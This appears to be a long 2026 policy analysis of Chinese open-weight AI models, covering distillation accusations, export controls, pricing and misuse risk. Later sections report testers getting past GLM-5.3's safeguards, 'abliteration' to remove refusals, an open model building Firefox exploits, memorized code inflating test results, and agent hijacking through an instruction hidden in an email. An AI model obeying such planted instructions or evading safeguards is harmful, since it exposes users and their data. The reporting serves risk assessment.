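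Outsiders found some supporting evidence. A screenshot showed Kimi K3 calling itself Claude, and an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A model trained on Claude's answers would be expected to do this. But the evidence doesn't show which Claude model the answers came from, or whether Moonshot collected them deliberately, since conversations with Claude are also widely available online.

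In September, Anthropic said Moonshot had secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, shown them Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's, and used the exchanges for training. Nearly 300,000 such requests came in one ten-day period, most of them to Anthropic's Opus models, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Anthropic counted more than 23 million Moonshot exchanges between May and July, and over 151 million for Alibaba. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

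Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*). But in November a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that better safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed the company and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

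This evidence makes it likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, a competitor, but the anonymous account from someone close to Moonshot supports the same conclusion. Officials' most prominent charge, that Moonshot copied Fable, has the least support, because the forwarded requests went mostly to Opus and Fable came out only weeks before Kimi K3. Nobody has shown how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that the model suggests Chinese laboratories "might actually just be really good at developing models".

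### Should distillation be illegal?

Distillation does not fit neatly into existing law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers copyright, unfair competition and trade secrets, and concludes that breach of contract is usually the strongest claim, because a laboratory's terms of service forbid distillation. But terms bind only those who agreed to them, so a company that buys Claude transcripts from a third party may not have broken any contract.

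Just Security says a laboratory that believes someone has stolen its intellectual property should go to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country. It considers using national security powers for this purpose an abuse. Amodei disagrees with the July industry letter on other points, but he says it asks for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with distillation and that he wants the same. Such frameworks would leave distillation legal and punish fraud or covert copying.

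In October, Washington sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI, using an intellectual property law it had never before applied to Chinese entities. Even narrow measures like this can bring retaliation. A week later, China proposed powers to punish foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

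Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, instead wants Congress to bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. He also wants it to declare that collecting data to train models is fair use, which is legal without the copyright owner's permission. He argues that the closed laboratories trained their models on everyone else's writing, so others should be able to train on those models' answers. He considers distillation nearly impossible to stop, because it is done by asking a model questions.

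His practical argument is stronger. American developers of open models obey the terms and Chinese ones don't, so the rule mainly handicaps Americans. Some American developers then train on the outputs of Chinese models that were trained on the outputs of American ones. He gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American start-up that used Chinese models to start part of its training. Under his law, it could have used American models directly.

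The law would reduce the closed laboratories' advantage, which might make them less willing to pay for the next model. It would also undermine Amodei's second measure, because even if only American companies could distil freely, one of them could publish the resulting weights and Chinese laboratories could download them. Thompson can reply that Chinese laboratories already have something similar, but the November reports suggest that the safeguards slow them down, which weakens his claim that stopping distillation is nearly impossible.

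### How well chip controls work

The November rule on remote access to chips shows what chip controls might do. Its threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 at 40% of its maximum speed does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so 750 of them could have trained Kimi K2 in about four months. They would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers who stay under the threshold could therefore train small and medium-sized models, but not new flagships.

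People familiar with the companies told Reuters that Z.ai's next flagship, due in November, might slip into 2027. They also said that Moonshot might need a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing. Existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so most of the effect is still only predicted. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that limits on distillation would probably hurt some Chinese laboratories sooner, because they affect the refinements between major releases. Limits on remote computing would do more to delay the flagships.

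Sceptics expect export controls to become less effective. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design instead of more computing power. A possible example is GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model released in November, which its developer, Z.ai, claimed matched models about three or four times as large. China may also learn to train on its own chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Huawei's processors can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks China's industry could end up less vulnerable to such controls. A similar assessment published by Just Security says export controls may buy time but can no longer decide who leads in AI.

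The case for export controls on weights is weaker. Chips are scarce objects that inspectors can trace, as Mishcon de Reya notes, while anyone can copy a file at almost no cost. A closed model's weights may never leave the United States, and Reddie asks what the company has then exported. Another article in Just Security says that controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Export controls can also send customers to other suppliers. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and promoted it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run.

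### Who gains from the alternatives

Critics suspect these measures would protect the same companies as a ban would. Just Security calls Anthropic's distillation policy an "indirect way of eliminating its major existing open source competitors". It warns that the government could approve American and European open models while using unproven accusations to exclude Chinese ones.

The charge is somewhat persuasive when applied to the chip controls. American laboratories already have access to large numbers of advanced chips, and the November rule exempts qualifying American companies from its restrictions on shipments to five other countries. If Chinese laboratories release flagship models half as often, American customers will have fewer cheap models to choose from, even without a ban. The controls would then slowly have part of the effect of the restriction that Amodei says he doesn't want.

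Amodei replies that he would want the same controls even if every Chinese company kept its models closed. Chip controls also don't restrict published weights or stop American developers from publishing more. And they hurt some incumbents, above all Nvidia, which loses sales. He answers the worry that tests burden small developers most by pointing to the exemption for less capable models, which Mishcon de Reya calls "the right structure", provided the laboratories don't set the thresholds by themselves.

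The closed laboratories want a "safe harbor" from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against distillation and other security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. American open releases are now occasional and voluntary. Because developers can't plan around them, they choose Chinese models instead.

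The trade would work only if the laboratories wanted the safe harbor enough to accept its terms. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already share information about distillation without it, so they might refuse. The timing of the releases would also matter. The institute cites a British government estimate that the best Chinese open models trail closed ones on hacking tasks by four to seven months. If other abilities follow a similar pattern, an American laboratory that published its models a year late would be offering worse models than Chinese laboratories already give away. If it published them after three months, the release might compete with its own paid service and give Chinese laboratories a nearly current model to learn from. The institute believes that some range of delays would avoid both problems, but admits that it may be narrow.

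## What open weights do to prices and competition

Restricting open models can protect the closed laboratories only if open models now take customers from them or force them to lower their prices. List prices from July 2026 suggest that they do. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, half the $30 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. But token prices are a poor guide to the cost of finished work, which is what customers want.

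### The cost of a finished task

Free weights save a company the expense of developing a model, but someone still has to pay for the chips and power to run it, and that expense rises with every request. Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, too much to fit in the memory of 17 Nvidia H100 chips. In ordinary software, serving one more customer costs next to nothing, which is why Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that people wrongly think of open models as free.

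What a customer pays for a task is roughly

cost = tokens used × price per token.

Models that reason step by step write out a lot of working before they answer, and customers pay for that working too. Suppose a task takes Sol 20,000 output tokens, which cost $0.60. If Kimi K3 also needs 20,000, the task costs $0.30, but if it needs 40,000, the task costs $0.60, the same as with Sol.

Thompson thought this had more or less happened, because Kimi K3 reportedly used so many more tokens than Sol. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives figures that suggest otherwise. They are the costs of running one set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on each model.

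| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of all the tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

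Kimi K3 used about 130 million output tokens on the tests, against a median of about 63 million for other models. Sol also used more than the median. If output tokens made up about 80% of Sol's bill, as they did of Kimi K3's, Sol used roughly 92 million. Kimi K3 would then have used 1.4 times as many tokens as Sol, which would cut its saving from 50% to 29%. Using twice as many would have wiped out the saving.

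Kimi K3 also scored slightly lower than Sol and worked at half the speed. A firm that repeats failed tasks pays, on average for each completed task, the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If Sol succeeds in 80% of attempts, Kimi K3 loses its remaining cost advantage when its own success rate falls below 57%.

Buyers could save much more by using slightly weaker models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says GLM-5.2 comes within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. The cost matches the table, but Taboga puts GLM-5.2 about five points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index. The cheapest model in the table is Grok 4.5, a closed American model that would stay on sale under a ban on Chinese models.

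However, the table may understate how much open weights can lower prices. Until Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, no other company could host Kimi K3, so its price in the table doesn't yet reflect competition between hosts. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model at launch in January 2025 and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

### Why customers stay with closed models

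Many customers have kept paying more for closed models. Taboga cites a study of usage between May and September 2025, which found that closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. Open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance, yet closed models handled around 80% of the tokens. The study estimated that moving more work to open models could save users worldwide about $25 billion a year.

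Taboga's explanation is that the model is only one part of the service people buy. A programmer who uses Claude Code also pays for the software that gives the model access to files, runs its commands and recovers from errors. A hospital or bank wants a supplier that promises to protect its data and accepts liability if something goes wrong. Switching also takes work, because staff have to rebuild connections to other software and retest everything.

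These attachments let a laboratory charge more before its customers leave. If moving would cost a firm $100,000 and it expects to use the new model for 20 months, it will pay up to $5,000 a month extra to stay, but it will leave if the difference is larger. The start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### Shares of usage

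The routing service OpenRouter provides the most detailed public figures on usage. Taboga used them to estimate the share that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens | The four laboratories' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
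| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The share hardly moved in the year after DeepSeek R1, then fell sharply in six months. Dawn reported a similar drop for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI alone, from 55% in January to 33% in June. But use of the four laboratories' closed models still nearly tripled between January and July, while use of everything else grew about 16-fold.

OpenRouter is designed for switching between models, so its customers are unusually free to switch. Its figures exclude ChatGPT and Claude subscribers, companies that buy directly from a laboratory or through a large cloud provider, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. "Everything else" also includes some closed Chinese models.

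Token shares also exaggerate closed models' loss of income. At average 2025 prices, closed models with 23% of the tokens would still bring in about 70% of the revenue. A model that uses twice as many tokens for the same job also appears twice as popular by this measure.

### Whether open models hold down closed prices

Thompson argued in a July Stratechery essay that the closed laboratories had little to fear. He gives the example of three suppliers of an identical product. Each can make ten units, at a cost of $10 per unit for A, $15 for B and $20 for C, and buyers want 25 units at a price of $20. The price settles at $20, since buyers need some of C's output and C won't sell for less. C earns no profit, while A earns $10 a unit. Thompson thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are probably in A's position, because their models need fewer tokens and they serve customers on a huge scale.

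The same example shows how the laboratories could gain from a ban. If the government shuts out C, only 20 units remain, and the price rises until buyers want only 20. A and B earn more without improving anything. The most expensive supplier can therefore hold down the price even though it never threatens to take over the market.

Thompson adds that the example doesn't describe the present market, because there are too few chips to meet demand for the best models. Anthropic and OpenAI can charge far more than their costs and still sell everything they can supply. A ban might therefore raise prices less than in the example, since American hosts that stopped running Chinese models could rent their chips to the closed laboratories. The ban's effect on prices would grow as chips became plentiful and the laboratories had to compete for customers.

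Stout disagrees, arguing that open-weight competition already constrains prices. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Demirer and colleagues, whose work Björkegren (2026) summarises in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. They found that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace moved with their relative prices and abilities. This means customers there treat the two as substitutes, as they must if competition between them is to limit prices.

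The prices of the best closed models have not collapsed. OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens in early 2025. Eighteen months later, Sol cost $30 and Fable 5 cost $50. Dawn reported in July that closed AI kept getting more expensive to use. But the newer models are much better, and they might have cost more without open models. Closed laboratories can also respond to open models by improving their products. Days after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index.

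Dean Ball of OpenAI worries that open models will discourage companies from investing in frontier ones. Stout replies that Ball can't claim both that a better model is very valuable and that free substitutes will remove the reason to build it. But both claims can be true if the better model's advantage is short-lived. A laboratory with a six-month lead can charge a high price for only six months, however much customers value the model.

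### What investors seemed to expect

Share prices are another way to judge the threat, because investors lose money if they get it wrong. Taboga compared how markets moved around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
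| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | No data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek said it had trained the model underlying R1 for about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Stanford's AI Index had estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $79 million. Analysts later questioned DeepSeek's figures, but at the time investors seem to have concluded that AI would need fewer chips, and they sold Nvidia shares. Nvidia's quarterly revenue instead rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between April 2025 and April 2026, as cheaper models led people to use AI more.

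Moonshot made no such claim about costs. Taboga thinks investors saw Kimi K3 as one more supplier at existing prices, which mainly hurt companies that sold similar models and little else. Z.ai fits that description, whereas Alibaba has shops, a cloud business and many other sources of income.

If investors had expected Kimi K3 to force American laboratories into deep price cuts, the futures for OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have fallen further. But these futures were weak evidence, because they were bets on unlisted companies, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few people can move the price. Both periods were during earnings seasons, and in July investors were also reassessing chip companies and reacting to renewed conflict between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't claim that either release caused the falls.

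Björkegren studied government bond yields around 47 AI model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. The estimates add up daily changes in yields, relative to their trend, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after. Yields on 30-year US Treasury bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones.

The gap between the two held up in most checks, including leaving out individual releases and changing the length of the window. Neither the models' test scores nor whether the open models were Chinese explained it. The rise around open releases was less certain, and in some tests it was indistinguishable from the ordinary trend.

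Björkegren suggests that open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest, which would push yields up. Investors might also expect faster growth from open models, or a greater chance of catastrophe. None of these explanations requires closed laboratories to cut their prices. The evidence on technology shares would be more relevant to whether they do, but it was too imprecise to show a consistent effect.

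### When openness pays

Two theoretical papers examine why a developer would open its model. Neither measures actual prices, but they help explain why cheap or open models today don't guarantee cheap ones later.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical market in which a developer sells access to a model, a company builds an application on it, and a rival developer enters in the second period. Openness in the paper ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights. It makes the first model easier to adapt, but some of what the developer publishes also helps the application company switch to the rival later. The experience the company gains with the first model gives it a reason to stay.

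If that experience matters little, the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. If it matters somewhat more, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make leaving harder. If it matters a great deal, the developer charges a low fee at first so that the customer gets thoroughly used to the model and finds it hard to leave, then earns the money back in the second period.

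For the same reason, a law that required full openness could backfire. The developer would no longer expect to keep the customer, so it would charge more right away instead of offering the low fee. The problem can disappear if experience with one model is useful with another. The theory doesn't establish how much of a programmer's experience with Claude carries over to Kimi.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, consider a rule like the European exemption for sufficiently open models. A general developer and a specialist agree how to divide their income, the developer chooses how open to be, and the specialist then improves the model. The developer keeps its model closed unless the penalty for doing so is at least

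*p* = *θ* × [(*δ* − *ε* − *c*) × *α*₁ + *α*₀].

*θ* is how open the rule requires the model to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *α*₀ and *α*₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work. The developer's share of the income from a closed model is *δ*. Opening the model instead improves the developer's reputation, a gain of *ε*, and saves running costs, *c*. The final *α*₀ stands for the cost of preparing the model for release, which the authors assume rises with its performance.

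When a developer earns a large share of the income from its closed model, the better the model is, the larger the penalty must be to get the developer to open it. A well-chosen rule can leave both the developer and the specialist better off if the model is weak, because the specialist improves it so much, but if the model is strong, the rule can at best shift income from the developer to the specialist. If the penalty is too small for the degree of openness the rule demands, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed.

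This fits the way American laboratories have published smaller models while keeping their best ones closed, but it fits Moonshot less well. The theory has only one general developer, so it can't represent a newcomer that gives away a strong model to take customers from an established competitor. It also leaves out safety.

### The dumping claim

Stout quotes Ball as attributing China's open models partly to "the normal Chinese strategy of aggressive exports". If that means dumping, or selling below cost, customers may pay less now but more later, when the surviving seller raises its prices.

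Whether Chinese models sell below cost depends on whether the product is the weights or the service of running them. Supplying another copy of the weights costs almost nothing, so a price of zero is close to that cost, though it doesn't repay the training. Running the model is a separate service, and Moonshot charges for it. American companies also host Chinese models, paying for their own chips and power. If they can make a profit at similar prices, Chinese subsidies don't explain why the models are cheap to use, although subsidies may still have helped pay for the training.

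Chinese governments support the industry. Taboga mentions state-guided investment funds, public spending on computing centres, and vouchers that reduce what companies pay for computing power. He warns against concluding that any particular price reflects a subsidy, because good engineering and commercial strategy can also lower prices. Kimi K3 cost more than three times as much to test as GLM-5.2, so its developer does not seem to be trying to undercut everyone. If Stratechery is right that Chinese models are no cheaper to run than American ones, the difference in price may come from high American profit margins.

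Stout doubted that a laboratory could recoup what it loses on free models. Even if it kept the weights of its next model private, customers could still use the old one. If a customer can do a month's work with an open model for $400, and a closed successor would save $100 in staff time, the customer would pay at most $500 for the successor. To charge much more, the laboratory would have to wait until its own old model and every competing open one had become obsolete.

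The low-fee strategy in Xu and colleagues' theory is a more plausible way to earn the money back, because it relies on customers' habits rather than on competitors failing. But the developer in that theory keeps its model partly closed, whereas a customer who has built everything around Kimi K3 can already buy the same model from another host.

A government might not care about getting its money back. If China paid for free models to weaken American laboratories, the policy could still be harmful even with no way to profit later, so the dumping claim would depend on China's aims.

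### Why Chinese laboratories publish weights

Thompson argues in Stratechery that China is making AI a commodity because its own industries need it. China leads in areas such as robotics, and robots become more useful when the AI that controls them is cheap. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping linked openness to AI's move "from the digital world into the physical world". Thompson also thinks China wants to stop the United States from gaining a one-sided advantage. He infers these motives from the speech and from China's industrial strengths. His inference seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone in Beijing sets model prices.

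The companies have their own reasons for releasing open weights. According to ChinaTalk, openness has won them trust and customers around the world but reduced their revenue. A shortage of chips makes that revenue easier to give up. Within days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all, so it could not have served some of the people who later ran the model elsewhere. Ball himself described the open-weight strategy as partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls".

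Alibaba's decisions also look driven more by business than by a government plan. By April 2026 it had kept its best model closed for the first time, while DeepSeek and Moonshot continued to publish theirs. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* took this as evidence of company strategy rather than government influence. In July, Alibaba said it would soon publish the weights of its new Qwen3.8 Max. Thompson suspected that Xi's speech contributed to this decision, so official encouragement may sometimes matter.

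### If the free models stop coming

By early July, China's Ministry of Commerce had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The report, which relies on unnamed sources, says the limits would probably raise costs for many businesses. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's speech called for security and control as well as openness, and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance them.

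ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the size limit in China's October draft export rules and none above the limit on training computation. The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. Exports of open-source AI may also get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). On 20 November, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the law firm Akin still considered the scope of the controls unsettled.

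Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Moonshot and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of their new models.

Shivam notes that the draft would leave paid online access alone, so Chinese laboratories could keep selling their best models abroad after they stopped giving them away. Giving models away and then charging for them would look more like dumping than anything they have done so far. American laboratories would still face Chinese competitors, but each new model would have one seller instead of many hosts. The weights already published would still limit what anyone could charge for work that a 2026 model does well enough.

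## How much danger open weights add, and what restrictions could prevent

The free weights that hold down prices are also available to criminals. Restrictions that make AI more expensive are justified only if they prevent enough harm to outweigh the higher prices. Whether they do depends on how much harm open weights add and how long a restriction could delay it.

### Estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out the usual method for estimating how much danger open weights add. An analyst names a specific threat, such as the theft of files from home computers, then works out how attackers could already carry it out and what already stops them. The marginal risk is the extra danger from releasing the model, after allowing for how easily defenders can adapt. Kapoor and colleagues found that most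 earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

Suppose 100 criminal groups attempt a certain attack each year, ten succeed, and each success costs the victims $1 million. After the release of a new model, 120 groups try and 15% succeed, so there are 18 successful attacks. Even if all 18 groups used the model, it has added $8 million of harm, not $18 million. If software makers then improve their defences enough to cut the success rate to 9%, the added harm falls to $0.8 million.

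The American government review that decided against restrictions in 2024 made this kind of comparison, as did OpenAI when it published gpt-oss in 2025. In 2024 the main alternatives to a new open model were search engines, textbooks and weaker models. By late 2026 attackers already had several capable open models, so new models are now compared mostly with those. Comparing each release with earlier ones can make a series of releases look safer than it is. If each of ten models adds 5% to the harm that was possible before it, no single release seems serious, but together they raise the possible harm by 63%.

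An experiment with the Firefox browser applies the method to a real threat. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, publishes the code of its security fixes before the update reaches users. An attacker who studies a fix can work out what flaw it repairs and attack users who haven't received the update. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, or access to a restricted closed model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI tested whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open model released in August, could do it alone. They succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

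The team had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and building a realistic test environment, so a novice with $1,000 could not simply have done the same. But once somebody shares a working set-up, other attackers can skip most of that expense. Existing defences also limited the attacks. Those on the latest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

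### How many months open models trail

Researchers often express the difference between open and closed models as a lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that matches it. Defenders can use that time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its closed model Mythos Preview. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The open model GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities on some tests, came out four months later.

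Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on it in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier. Open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the average as around three months in October 2025, so the lag had not shrunk. The British government's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other organisations' data.

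UK AISI ran its own hacking tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. In a longer test, models had to break into a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

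Estimates for GLM-5.3 vary more. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that it trails by six to seven months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimates about four, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
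| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| UK AISI, December 2025 | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| NIST, September 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

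The true lag could be longer or shorter than these figures. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concludes that public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the lag, because testers often reach open models through outside hosts, some of which serve a worse version. UK AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

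An open model's lag behind closed models also doesn't measure its marginal risk, which depends on how much better it is than the previous open model or a jailbroken closed model. Testers usually switch off a closed model's safeguards to see everything it can do, but criminals have to get past them. An open model that trails by six months may therefore still be the most useful hacking tool available to most criminals.

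### What Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 add for attackers

Measured that way, Kimi K3 was a fairly small step. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it before Moonshot published the weights (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). On ExploitBench, in which models attack 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never made the target run the attacker's own code, which is the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

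On the simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. An attacker who can keep trying may not mind a low success rate. With a one-in-ten success rate, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with two attempts at seven in ten. UK AISI estimated that one run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 22 attempts at that price would cost about $1,000.

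That calculation is probably too favourable to the attacker, because the simulated network had no staff or security software to notice repeated failures. It also rests on one success in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 40%. The security firm Irregular, which ran K3 on its own computers, found it particularly good at adapting published attack techniques to new conditions (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). This would help a moderately skilled attacker do more with knowledge that is already public.

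GLM-5.3, released the next month, was a bigger step. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it produced a complete working attack in 50 of Anthropic's 410 attempts at ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In a test by Irregular, it completed three of 13 attacks modelled on real incidents at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, The Straits Times reported.

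Some of this skill may come from memorized code. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model's training data included many of the original programs, and code it had memorized contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also used memorized code. GLM-5.3 might do worse on a company's private software, though much of the software that criminals attack contains open-source code.

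Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers had similar results. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and none of the companies hosting it, including Z.ai, stopped the Firefox experiment, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise. Attackers with the weights can also remove the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse, a technique called "abliteration". According to Kumari, Anthropic did this and found that the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

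There is much less public evidence about biology, the subject that worries Amodei most. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. The lag may be shorter in biology than in hacking, since GLM-5.3 and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 79.6% and 80.6% on a biology benchmark, between GPT-6 Astra's 78.9% and Claude Opus 5.5's 81.9% (IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). But those figures come from Moonshot, Kimi's developer, and the benchmark covers ordinary research problems, not weapons.

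Confirmed cases of misuse reveal less than tests do about how much danger the newest models add. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malicious software that used an open Qwen model to generate commands to run on infected computers, and tentatively linked it to the Russian hacking group APT28. The hackers could easily have written these simple file-collecting commands themselves, so the model probably added little. The following month the security company ESET reported ransomware that used gpt-oss, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. Since nobody monitors downloaded models, other cases have probably gone unnoticed.

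### Danger to the people who use the models

An open model can also harm the company that uses it. Many companies now use AI agents, programs that read messages and take actions on their own. In an attack called agent hijacking, somebody can hide an instruction in an email, such as "send me the saved passwords", hoping the agent obeys it.

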